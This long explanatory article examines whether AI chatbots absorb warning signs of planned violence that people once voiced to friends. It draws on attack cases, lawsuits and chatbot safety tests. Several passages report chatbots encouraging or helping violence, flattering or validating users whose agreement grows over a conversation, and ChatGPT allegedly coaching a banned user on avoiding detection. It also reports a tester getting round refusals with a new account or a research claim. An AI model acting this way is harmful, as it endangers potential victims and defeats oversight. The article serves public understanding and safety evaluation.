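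Listeners are also more likely to react with alarm or disbelief to a murder plan than to suicidal thoughts. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts can hope for sympathy, and a friend who responds well may make it easier to confide again. If someone planning a murder tells his friends and they recoil, their reaction may lead him to turn to a chatbot. They would already have heard the first warning, and would miss only later ones, which might include the date or the weapon.

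Applying the trial's average to attackers is also risky because they are so rare. If one person in a million carries out a mass shooting in a given year, the chance that a trial of 625 people includes one of them is about 1 in 1,600. The average effect in the trial could be small because AI has a small effect on everyone, or because it has a large effect on a few people and none on the rest. Attackers could easily belong to either of those groups. Some are so isolated that they have little contact left to lose, but most of the active shooters in the FBI's study still saw someone in person.

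The studies of companion chatbots enrolled only adults, but young attackers seem especially likely to leak their plans, and their classmates are often the ones who report a plot. Teenagers may also be quicker than adults to take a problem to a chatbot. If chatbots replace more conversations among teenagers than among adults, studies of adults will underestimate the loss in schools, where leakage has helped most to prevent attacks.

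## What the known cases show

Attackers are too rare to turn up in surveys or trials, so direct evidence about them must come from individual cases. In at least five attacks since January 2025, the attacker used ChatGPT beforehand. To judge whether the chatbot hid a warning, we need to know what the attacker told it, what other people knew, who could have acted, and whether a person would otherwise have heard the same thing.

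### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant. She wounded 27 other people before killing herself.

She had been sharing fantasies of mass violence with ChatGPT for more than a year, according to a complaint against its provider, OpenAI. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government filed the complaint in December 2026, and ABC News reports that it quotes her chat logs. She had also told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, which would have helped the police find her.

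In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated review system flagged her account for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police. Mother Jones reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, so OpenAI banned the account without notifying any authorities.

The plaintiffs allege that a team of threat assessment and counterterrorism specialists at OpenAI urged the company to report her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for the failure to tell the police about the account.

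OpenAI behaved much like many human bystanders. Its staff noticed something alarming and discussed it, but the company did not report it because it saw no imminent attack. OpenAI has said it must weigh the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit could cause a family. Many of the people Eisenman and colleagues interviewed about reporting a friend had similar worries.

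After the ban, Van Rootselaar signed in with another account and told ChatGPT that she had lost the first one over violent content. According to the complaint, it then coached her on avoiding detection, and she kept discussing mass murder with it for months. Her last exchange with it, on the day of the attack, was about school shootings. OpenAI says it found the second account only after the attack.

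OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of the chats and has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. Both sides could be right about the exchanges they cite, since ChatGPT could have refused those requests and still answered many others. Neither side has published the total number of requests.

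The public record has improved since September, when Mother Jones published an account of the chats. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) pointed out that Mother Jones did not disclose its sources. On 3 December a federal judge in San Francisco refused to keep the quoted conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions. The parties have yet to settle whether the complete logs will become public, so for now outsiders are reading extracts that one side or the other chose.

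Even the complete logs might not include everything she told a chatbot. In the autumn of 2025, after a run of cautious replies, she wrote that she disliked the new version of ChatGPT and would use another AI tool. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent, according to OpenAI's court filing as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If she switched, another provider may hold some of what she wrote in her last months.

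#### What people around her knew

Some people knew of Van Rootselaar's troubles. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Officers at one point confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though the authorities say she used other guns in the attack. On social media she had signalled a desire to harm herself and others and engaged heavily with violent and extremist content.

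Different people therefore knew about different warning signs. Doctors knew about the hospital stays, police knew about the fire and the guns, and strangers could see her posts. She had dropped out of school several years earlier, so she was no longer seen every day by classmates and teachers, who report many school plots. How much her mother knew isn't public.

Prosecutors allege that Melody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, knew far more than any of them. In October 2026 they charged her with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country, and a grand jury indicted her on 14 October. She is charged as James Cody Bryant and early reports call her a man, but she uses female pronouns, according to The Canadian Press' *Alleged Tumbler Ridge mass shooting conspirator set to enter plea* (2026).

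The two met online years before the attack, while Van Rootselaar was in an institution for the first time. They later lost touch, but prosecutors allege that they were in contact every day for the last six months before the attack. ABC News' *Washington state man charged with helping Canadian mass shooter plan for attack* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar allegedly often talked to Bryant about using guns to murder her family and others. She also allegedly sent him videos of herself practising and revealed that she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's gun safe and was hiding them in her room.

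Bryant allegedly gave tactical advice and sent money for parts of an explosive device. She also allegedly argued against attacking a school because too many of the victims would be young, and suggested other kinds of target. On the morning of the attack, Van Rootselaar allegedly told her that she had killed two relatives and was going to commit the shooting. Prosecutors say Bryant told nobody. The FBI says she had the information and the ability to alert police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged for conspiring with Tumbler Ridge killer* (2026).

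No jury has heard these allegations. In December Bryant renewed a request for release, and her lawyers and the prosecutors disagree about what the messages reveal, according to News Made Clear's *Melody Bryant seeks release in US case over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

#### Whether ChatGPT replaced a person

If the allegations are true, Van Rootselaar confided in both ChatGPT and Bryant during the same months, so the chats did not replace confiding in a person. Bryant may also have known more that mattered to the police than the chats contained, since she allegedly knew where the stolen guns were.

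The earlier months are less clear. Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT began at least half a year before her daily contact with Bryant, and she and Bryant had been out of touch for part of the time since 2023. In early 2025 ChatGPT may have been the main place where she talked about killing people. Without it she might have looked for a human listener sooner, or she might have kept to her posts and her own thoughts. The daily contact with Bryant started about two months after the ban, but she had opened a second account by some point in those months, so we can't conclude that the ban led her to confide in a person.

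It is also uncertain whether a report in June 2025 would have saved anyone. Police had already visited the house, and guns they had taken from it had been returned, so one more report might have changed nothing. But an officer who knew about the fire, the hospital stays and the chats together would have had a much stronger reason to ask about the gun safe. Nobody combined this information, and the same was true in the case of Matti Saari, the Finnish student whom police interviewed the day before his attack.

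Online records led the police to Bryant only after the attack. According to an RCMP statement (2026), information from one of the platforms Van Rootselaar had used led the RCMP to contact the US Department of Homeland Security within days of the attack. The FBI's investigation followed. The statement does not name the platform. The RCMP's investigation remains open, and Canadian charges are still possible.

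### Florida State University, April 2025

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others near the student union at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, who was a student there. His trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026, and court filings put more than 200 AI messages into evidence, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

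Ikner told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happened in court to people who had attacked schools. He also asked practical questions about weapons and the campus, the last about three minutes before the shooting started. A lawsuit by a victim's family alleges that he spent months discussing Nazism and earlier mass shootings with ChatGPT and described his loneliness and depression to it.

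None of the messages quoted in these accounts plainly states that he meant to attack anyone. In threat assessment terms, most of them look like research and identification with earlier attackers, and few look like leakage. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has argued in court that it could not have known what he was planning. The family responds that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots". A friend who had listened to the same despair and interest in massacres for months might have recognized the danger, though many friends of past attackers did not.

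Only OpenAI could have acted on the chats, and it linked the account to Ikner after the shooting, when it gave the information to the police. Even if the last question had been detected immediately, three minutes would have been too short for anyone to respond, but the earlier conversations left much more time.

Neither Mother Jones nor NPR reports that he told a friend or relative about a plan. His loneliness could mean that he had nobody to tell, in which case the chats didn't keep anyone from hearing a warning. But if a chatbot had gradually replaced his friends, he would probably have described himself as lonely too.

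Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that prosecutors would bring murder charges if a person had given Ikner the same answers. He was comparing ChatGPT to a helper, which is what prosecutors allege Bryant was. When a chatbot takes the place of an accomplice, the police don't lose a warning, because the accomplice wouldn't have given them one.

### Pirkkala and Las Vegas, 2025

In two other attacks, the known chats show preparation but little sign of confiding. A 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to help him prepare, according to court documents that CNN obtained and Mother Jones cites. Varga's figure of about six months covers the whole preparation. Finnish authorities say he made hundreds of queries, including some about mass killings and hiding evidence.

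In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading surveillance. OpenAI said ChatGPT's replies contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

Ten years ago, people could have typed most of these questions into a search engine, and no friend would have heard them. The questions therefore fit the hypothesis that chatbots replace private searching. The veteran might once have asked former colleagues about explosives and made one of them suspicious, but nothing reported about the case suggests he considered asking them.

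Mother Jones describes what the two attackers typed but not what their families, friends or classmates had noticed. So neither account shows whether those people missed a warning or whether confiding in the chatbot kept one from reaching them. The Finnish case does show that a provider may hold months of evidence. Hundreds of queries over nearly four months make a much longer record than a single remark to a classmate, although each query might look like curiosity or homework when read alone.

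### Stewartville, Minnesota, December 2025

The Stewartville attack offers the best view of what an attacker told a chatbot and the people around him. Before dawn on 12 December 2025, a school wrestling team was waiting for a bus outside Stewartville High School. Logan Moyer, a 19-year-old former student who had coached the team as a volunteer, shot one of the wrestlers in the back with a rifle and then killed himself. The wrestler survived.

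Riedman Report's *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack* draws on about 100 pages of documents that a local newspaper obtained. Moyer had been close to the boy he shot. Three months before the attack, Moyer told the boy he was going to kill himself, and the boy quit the team and cut off contact. That autumn, Moyer left a football game early and texted his parents about harming himself. They rushed home and found him crying and hysterical. With their pastor's help, they found an adult he could talk to.

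A week before the shooting, he asked ChatGPT about getting into heaven after a "crime of hatred", and whether a man who kills someone, repents and then kills himself goes to heaven or hell. Investigators found the conversation on his phone after his death. Despite its title, the article does not report ChatGPT's answer.

His parents, the pastor and the victim knew something about his suicidal feelings. The article doesn't mention anyone who knew he was thinking of killing someone else. That thought appears only in the chat, where he phrased it as a hypothetical question.

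Of the five attacks, this is the best candidate for displacement. A churchgoing young man might naturally ask a pastor whether God forgives a murderer, and Moyer's pastor already knew he was in trouble. If Moyer had asked him, the pastor would have heard the question alongside everything else he knew about Moyer, and the phrase "crime of hatred" might have led him to ask whom Moyer hated.

However, the same facts are also consistent with Moyer asking ChatGPT something he would never have asked a person. He may have turned to it because he couldn't bear to ask the pastor, and without it he might have looked up the answer or said nothing. He was willing to tell people he wanted to die, but we don't know whether he would have told any of them he wanted to kill.

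The people around him could have acted even without seeing the chat. His parents left two rifles and a container of ammunition under the basement stairs, and he used one of the rifles. They said nobody had touched the guns for three or four years. Locking the rifles away would have made sense for his own safety, whatever he was thinking about the wrestler.

### Other prosecutions and lawsuits

A case outside these five attacks also bears on confiding. A Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. Court documents cited by Mother Jones describe ChatGPT as his "best friend" and "therapist", and he used it to justify his thinking. Nothing reported about the mass attackers describes a chatbot in a human role as directly. But his victims had heard from him, so they could still go to the police.

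In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs, including that she had tried to poison him. If he shared this suspicion only with ChatGPT, no relative had the chance to contradict it. But the allegation concerns delusion more than a plan, so even an attentive relative might have noticed that he was ill without realizing he was dangerous.

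A lawsuit reported in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to help her murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. These allegations are also untested.

Chat logs now appear in many kinds of prosecutions, including some that don't concern targeted violence. In November 2026, a man was convicted in a retrial over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. He had asked ChatGPT about liability for a fire started by a cigarette, as the title of IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) indicates. His question concerned legal blame, and we can't infer from it whether he would have warned anybody of a fire.

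### Confidential threat cases

All the cases so far became public because somebody died, got hurt or went to court. Threat assessors also see cases in which they step in early. One practitioner described half a dozen of these to Mother Jones, mostly in workplaces. He said chatbots mirror a person's thoughts and can be very good at "the care and feeding of a delusion".

Investigators found those chats only after opening the cases for other reasons, so each person had given some other sign that reached somebody, and the chatbot had not hidden everything. It would help to know what the sign was. If a colleague had heard the person talk about shooting the boss, the person was still confiding in people. If the colleague had only seen strange behaviour, the person might have told the chatbot what they would once have told someone who could have explained that behaviour. Mother Jones does not report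 what the signs were, understandably, since the investigations are confidential.

The practitioner thinks other cases like these go unnoticed because most companies "don't even know to look for them". Providers also rarely look at business accounts, which an AI industry source called "a total blind spot". More than nine million people use ChatGPT through such accounts. Mother Jones does not say whether the people in the half-dozen cases used business or personal accounts.

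The next table sets the attacks and the confidential cases side by side.

| Case | What the chatbot received | What other people knew | Who could have acted | Sign that it replaced a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Over a year of violent fantasies and requests for help | Hospital stays, a fire, violent posts; allegedly the whole plan, in Bryant's case | OpenAI, police, family, allegedly Bryant | Little in the last six months; unclear before that |
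| Florida State University | Suicidal thoughts, loneliness, questions about shooters and weapons | No confidant named in Mother Jones or NPR | OpenAI, if it had recognised the pattern | Cannot tell |
| Pirkkala | Hundreds of queries about preparation | Not described by Mother Jones | OpenAI | Looks more like a replacement for searching |
| Las Vegas | Questions about explosives and surveillance | Not described by Mother Jones | OpenAI | Looks more like a replacement for searching |
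| Stewartville | A hypothetical question about killing, repentance and suicide | Suicidal feelings, but apparently no wish to kill others | Parents, pastor, OpenAI | Possible: the question was one for a pastor |
| Half a dozen confidential cases | Requests for technical information; delusional thinking | Enough to start an investigation | Threat assessors, who did | Cannot tell |

### What so few cases can establish

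Van Rootselaar's case shows that a provider can learn of violent fantasies months before an attack and tell nobody. If the charges against Bryant hold up, that case shows that a person can confide in a chatbot and a human being during the same period, so using a chatbot doesn't always stop an attacker from telling people. Moyer's case shows that people can know about someone's despair when that person has talked about killing only to a chatbot.

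The known cases can't show how often any of this happens. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, so some attackers would be among them even if it had no effect on violence or on confiding. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, about 19 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If 20 people of that age carried out attacks in a year and were as likely as their peers to have asked for such advice, about four of them would have done so, and reporters would find their messages.

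The way cases come to light further biases the evidence. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot about a planned attack. Fifty of them also tell a person, and the other 50 tell nobody else. The people who were told stop 20 of the first 50 attacks, and chatbot providers stop none.

| | Told a person too | Told only the chatbot | Share who told a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planners | 50 | 50 | 50% |
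| Attacks that go ahead | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Plots that listeners stop | 20 | 0 | 100% |

A journalist and a threat assessor could draw different conclusions about the same 100 people. The journalist, who studies the attacks, will conclude that only 38 per cent of these planners told anyone, and may blame the chatbot. The threat assessor, who sees only the plots that listeners reported, will find that all the planners told someone, and may conclude that chatbots do not hide warning signs. The five attacks resemble the journalist's sample and the confidential cases are closer to the assessor's, which may be one reason they leave such different impressions.

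Both samples also leave out people who confide a violent idea to a chatbot and then drop it, whether or not the chatbot helped them do so, because nobody searches their phones. They may also miss people who run a model on their own computer or delete their chats, since investigators might find no sign that a chatbot was involved.

Five attacks are also too few to reveal a change in leakage. About half of American mass shooters before chatbots told someone about their plans. If each of the five attackers had the same 50 per cent chance of doing so, there would be about a 19 per cent chance that at most one of them told anyone. So even if thorough investigations found that only Van Rootselaar had told a person about the plan, the low number could be due to chance. The right baseline is also uncertain, because Pirkkala and Stewartville were attacks on schools or their pupils, where past rates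 were higher, and the Las Vegas explosion was not a mass shooting.

More cases would improve estimates of the rates but would not by themselves show what an attacker would have done without the chatbot. The best evidence of that would be the attacker's own words. If an attacker had told a chatbot that he had meant to tell his brother, but felt better now and would not bother, that would come close to proving displacement in his case. The published extracts from these attackers' chats contain nothing like that, but most of their messages remain unpublished, and few people explain to a chatbot whom they have decided not to tell.

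## How chatbots answer a user who voices violent intent

When Daniel tells his sister that the manager will not live to see Christmas, she may laugh, argue, look frightened or ask what he means. Her reaction shows him how the idea looks to someone else, and she can tell other people afterwards. A chatbot can answer the same remark in several ways:

| Reply | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|
| Help | It answers his questions about how to carry out the attack |
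| Encouragement | It agrees that the manager deserves to suffer |
| Validation | It tells him that anyone would be angry after losing a job that way |
| Refusal | It declines to discuss the subject |
| Discouragement | It tells him that violence would be wrong and would ruin his own life |
| Redirection | It urges him to tell his sister, or a crisis line, what he has just typed |

A chatbot can validate, refuse and redirect in the same reply. Validation isn't always a mistake, since therapists also talk with patients about thoughts of harming others. Refusal keeps the chatbot from helping, but nobody else learns of the plan. Only redirection, which means encouraging the user to tell a person or a service what they have told the chatbot, could get the warning to someone who might act on it. Researchers have measured redirection far less often than the other replies.

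### Conversations with real users

The most detailed evidence from real conversations comes from people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 such users, many of them members of a support group. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

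The researchers defined 28 kinds of message. They had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and score how well it fitted each definition. Gemini flagged 133 messages in which a user seemed to threaten, plan or wish to physically harm someone. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82. The team then looked at the three messages after each confirmed one, which would normally include two replies from the chatbot. They did the same for 69 messages about suicide or self-harm.

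| What the chatbot did within three messages | After violent thoughts | After suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged the harm | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 33.3% | 9.9% |

On these figures, chatbots discouraged suicide more than three times as often as violence, and encouraged violence more than three times as often as suicide. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

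Elsewhere in the article, Moore and colleagues put the rate of encouraging or facilitating violence at 17 per cent, about half the figure in the table. They used a single category for encouragement and practical help, so the two figures can't refer to different kinds of reply. The table's 33.3 per cent is the estimated chance that at least one of the next three messages falls into that category. The researchers don't explain what the 17 per cent counts. It could cover only the chatbot's first reply, or they may have mistakenly given the rate for discouraging violence, which is 16.7 per cent. They probably meant the higher figure, since they also refer to a third of cases in the introduction.

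Neither figure is precise, because the researchers checked the users' violent messages by hand but used Gemini to label most of the replies. When they reread ten replies that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, a majority of the human readers agreed with only three of the labels. Agreement was also three in ten for the labels for discouraging violence and for validating violent feelings. If seven in ten of the labels behind the 33 per cent figure were wrong, the true rate of encouragement would be about 10 per cent. Gemini may have been more accurate on replies that came straight after a violent message, when the subject was clear, but a sample of ten is too small to tell.

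The users were also unusual, because all of them had come forward, or had relatives come forward for them, because a chatbot had harmed them. Only two of the 19 sent more than four violent messages, so a few troubled relationships with a chatbot could account for much of the result. The logs prove that chatbots have encouraged users who voiced violent thoughts, but they can't show how often this happens among users in general.

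Moore and colleagues had no separate category for referring users to outside help. They counted a referral as discouraging self-harm, but their definition of discouraging violence mentions only arguing against it, calming the user down and refusing to assist. The study therefore doesn't show how often chatbots told users who voiced violent intent to talk to somebody.

### Tests with invented users

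In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, worked with CNN to put similar requests to ten chatbots and compare the answers. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

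*Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*, from thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes fictional boys who first showed signs of mental distress, then asked about past attacks, and finally asked about targets and weapons. A friend who heard this sequence would have had good reason to worry before the last question.

Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their replies, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of replies. Only My AI and Claude refused more often than not. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76 per cent of its replies, and it often offered a suicide prevention or crisis line. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases. Copilot once said it needed to be careful but then gave detailed advice.

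CCDH and CNN published the results on 11 March 2026, based on more than 700 replies, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Each chatbot gave about 70 replies, or roughly four per scenario. Gizmodo called the findings alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. A sample this size can separate a chatbot that nearly always helps from one that usually refuses, but it can't rank those in between.

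CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that the requests should have been met with "an immediate and total refusal". That is a sensible rule for questions about weapons, but a refusal doesn't resolve whatever trouble led a distressed 13-year-old to ask, and it leaves his parents unaware of it. Claude at least gave him crisis lines, where he could talk to a person, though a helpline worker can't check whether there is a gun in the house.

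Mother Jones ran a much smaller test, a simulated planning session with ChatGPT on 14 April 2026. The reporter never stated an intention to murder anyone but came close, for instance by mentioning the weapons of earlier school shooters. On the first account, ChatGPT became cautious when the reporter said the shooting would not take place at a range. The reporter opened a second account in about a minute, and there ChatGPT gave advice and praise for much of a 20-minute conversation. It later began refusing, complied briefly when the reporter claimed to be doing research, and refused again.

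One reporter's test isn't enough to measure how often ChatGPT fails, but it shows that the same person can get very different treatment in two conversations on the same day. A user who is refused therefore has reason to try again, and most people would find it easier to start a new chat than to find someone else to confide in after worrying a sister.

A threat assessment expert who read the whole exchange criticised both what ChatGPT said and what it left out. He told Mother Jones that young people who plan mass shootings are often deeply unsure about going through with it, and that nothing in the replies addressed such doubts. He thought a listener should ask what is wrong, show care and, at the right moment, say something like "Tell someone—an adult—that you are having these thoughts". The reporter's character voiced no doubts, so the test doesn't show how ChatGPT would have answered a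 user who did.

ISD published the largest of these tests of violent or extremist talk in July 2026. Its analysts held 180 ten-exchange conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and three companion apps, and scored all 1,800 replies. The invented users expressed hatred of Jews, women or migrants. Some were only curious about extremist ideas, some already held them, and some wanted to act on them.

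ISD analysed one chatbot, Arya, separately because it differed so much from the others. Arya belongs to Gab, a social network scrutinised for its use by far-right extremists, and 162 of Arya's 180 replies counted as high risk. The next table covers the other nine chatbots and leaves out replies that offered counterarguments without taking a side, changed the subject or ended the discussion.

| Reply | User is curious | User already holds extremist views | User wants to act |
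|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and gave detailed guidance or resources | 45% | 42% | 36% |
| Challenged the user without them | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 25% | 14% | 20% |
| Encouraged or escalated | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The chatbots challenged users about equally often at every stage, in 53 to 57 per cent of replies. But they gave guidance or resources less often as the user moved towards action, when the user most needs someone else to get involved. ISD counts factual explanations as well as sources of support as guidance or resources, so the fall alone doesn't show whether the chatbots redirected users to support less often.

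None of the ten chatbots ISD tested told a user to commit violence, and they almost always argued against it. In the CCDH test, however, most chatbots were willing to help. The results probably differ because ISD's users mostly talked about their beliefs and what to do about them, while CCDH's asked for practical information. A chatbot that condemns violence can still answer a later question about rifles.

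Companion apps challenged users less. Only 3 per cent of their replies combined a challenge with guidance or resources, and two of the three apps, Nomi and Replika, most often accepted what the user said. Some replies that avoided the subject made no sense. Replika answered one hostile remark about Jews by thanking the tester for a pair of jeans. A friend who changes the subject may still worry and tell someone later, but when a chatbot changes the subject, the user's family learns nothing.

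### Why long conversations are harder

The signs of a violent plan may emerge only across several messages. A user might ask how to appeal against a dismissal, mention a week later that he has stopped sleeping, and later ask when warehouse shifts usually change. Each message is ordinary by itself, so only someone who connects them would see a reason to worry.

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much it matters whether a user reveals warning signs all at once or gradually. They wrote a conversation about everyday tasks, such as what to cook and how to reply to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single sign amounted to a crisis. In one version the user gave all five in the 21st message, and in the other they were spread across the conversation. Three community mental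 health workers had decided in advance whether a good reply in each scenario would suggest support while finishing the task or put the task aside to discuss the concern.

The study, from November 2026, covers more than 7,400 conversations with six models. When the signs appeared together, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 met the workers' standard in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations. When the user scattered the signs, those four models met it in 3 to 6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it in 68 to 97 per cent of conversations when the signs appeared together and in 59 to 87 per cent when they were scattered. Opus 5 did best of the six, but it still fell short in 13 per cent of the conversations with scattered signs.

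None of the scenarios involved a plan to hurt anyone. A chatbot might find violent intent easier to spot than depression, because mentions of weapons and targets stand out more than mentions of lost sleep. But someone planning an attack has a reason to hide it, while most depressed people who mention a symptom in passing aren't trying to deceive the chatbot.

Agreement can also build up over a conversation. ISD scored each reply from one (no risk) to five (critical), and the average for the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first exchange to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose most, from 1.4 to 2.9. In some conversations, it rejected extremist ideas early on but had adopted them by the end. Claude's score did not rise. Once a chatbot had accepted a user's framing, it accepted the user's framing again in the next reply 39 per cent of the time.

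ISD suggests two possible reasons. A chatbot's early objections may carry less weight as the conversation gets longer, and companies may train chatbots in ways that favour agreeing with users. Other evidence suggests that chatbots tend to agree with users in general. Moore and colleagues found some form of flattery or affirmation in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages in their logs. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone.

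Some of the increase in ISD's scores may arise because its analysts could write their own follow-up questions and press harder wherever they noticed a weakness, which would make later replies look worse. But Common Sense Media (2025) found the same pattern when it tested chatbots on teenagers' mental health. The chatbots gave good, apparently scripted answers to clear statements of distress, then missed hints and lost track of the problem in longer conversations.

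Real conversations can be far longer than any of these tests. One user in the study by Moore and colleagues exchanged 5,067 messages with a chatbot in a single conversation, while each of ISD's test conversations had 20. Nobody knows whether the rise in risk that ISD measured would continue or level off in conversations that long. A friend, by contrast, would probably become more worried if Daniel returned to the subject every week.

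Fiction and curiosity make violent intent harder to recognize because a novelist and an attacker may type the same request. A Texas teenager spent hours asking ChatGPT to create scenarios in which he attacked his school, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mother Jones cites. He may have been planning an attack, but he is not known to have committed any violence. His sessions would look much the same whether he was rehearsing a plan or fantasizing with no intent to act.

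Moore and colleagues also had difficulty separating role play from sincere statements. They revised their instructions to Gemini many times to help it tell the two apart, but their human readers still rejected 51 of the 133 messages it had flagged as violent. Users can also move from fiction to sincere belief. One of the 19 users began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a conscious version of one of the characters.

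A chatbot that treated every violent story as a plan would insult many writers and gamers. Friends face the same uncertainty, but they usually know more about the person. Daniel's sister, for example, knows that he has never written a story and that he really did lose his job.

### Training chatbots to use context

AI companies are trying to give chatbots some of this background. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, a month after the Mother Jones test, describes two changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user said earlier in the same conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about worrying remarks in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. If Daniel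 threatened the manager on Monday and asked about the warehouse on Thursday, a note about the threat could change Thursday's answer.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult simulated conversations in which the danger became clear over time. In long single conversations, safe replies improved by 16 per cent for harm to others and 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm. When the signs were spread across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 per cent for harm to others and 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm.

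These figures measure relative improvement, not how safe the replies became. A rise from 50 to 58 per cent is a 16 per cent improvement, and so is a rise from 80 to 93 per cent. But no model can give safe replies more than 100 per cent of the time, so a 52 per cent improvement means that ChatGPT had previously passed at most 66 per cent of the hard tests in which a user revealed a danger to others across several conversations.

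Peart and colleagues published their results six months later, and GPT-5.5 was among the four models that rarely responded well to scattered signs. This suggests that better recognition of acute danger may not extend to someone whose distress shows only in passing remarks. For targeted violence, that could mean missing the early stage, when there is the most time to help. The result doesn't prove that OpenAI's training failed, because OpenAI concentrated on acute danger while Peart and colleagues used signs that fell short of a crisis, and the two teams may have tested different versions of the model.

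Safety summaries may also do little about a user who opens a new account, as the Mother Jones reporter did and as Jesse Van Rootselaar did after her ban. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the summaries would carry over to the new account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so today's chatbots may do better or worse.

### Refusal and redirection

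Suppose two chatbots each refuse to help 95 of 100 users who describe a planned attack. Only the second also asks 60 of the users whether anyone else knows, and suggests a friend or relative they could tell. A test that scored only refusal would give both chatbots 95 per cent and miss this difference.

Most of the published results don't show clearly how often chatbots direct users to other people for help. The coverage of the CCDH test mentions that Claude often offered crisis lines but gives no rate, and it doesn't report whether any chatbot told the supposed 13-year-olds to speak to a parent or teacher. OpenAI's measure of safe replies combines calming the user, refusing details and pointing to safer alternatives. ISD presents as promising a conversation in which Claude recognised that the user was being drawn into extremism and suggested difficult conversations with people the user trusted,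 but its scoring has no separate category for such replies.

Peart and colleagues come closest to measuring redirection, because the mental health workers in their study expected the chatbot to bring up support as well as avoid doing harm. Common Sense Media likewise argues that a chatbot should aim to hand the user over quickly to human care in mental health conversations. A similar test for violent intent could record whether the chatbot asks if anyone else knows, whether it suggests telling someone, and whether that person is a professional or someone the user already trusts.

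The last distinction matters because a relative may be able to lock a gun away, which a therapist usually can't. OpenAI reported in its court filing how many times ChatGPT suggested professional help to Van Rootselaar, which is a rare measurement of redirection in a real case. That count doesn't measure how often, if ever, ChatGPT suggested that she talk to somebody she knew.

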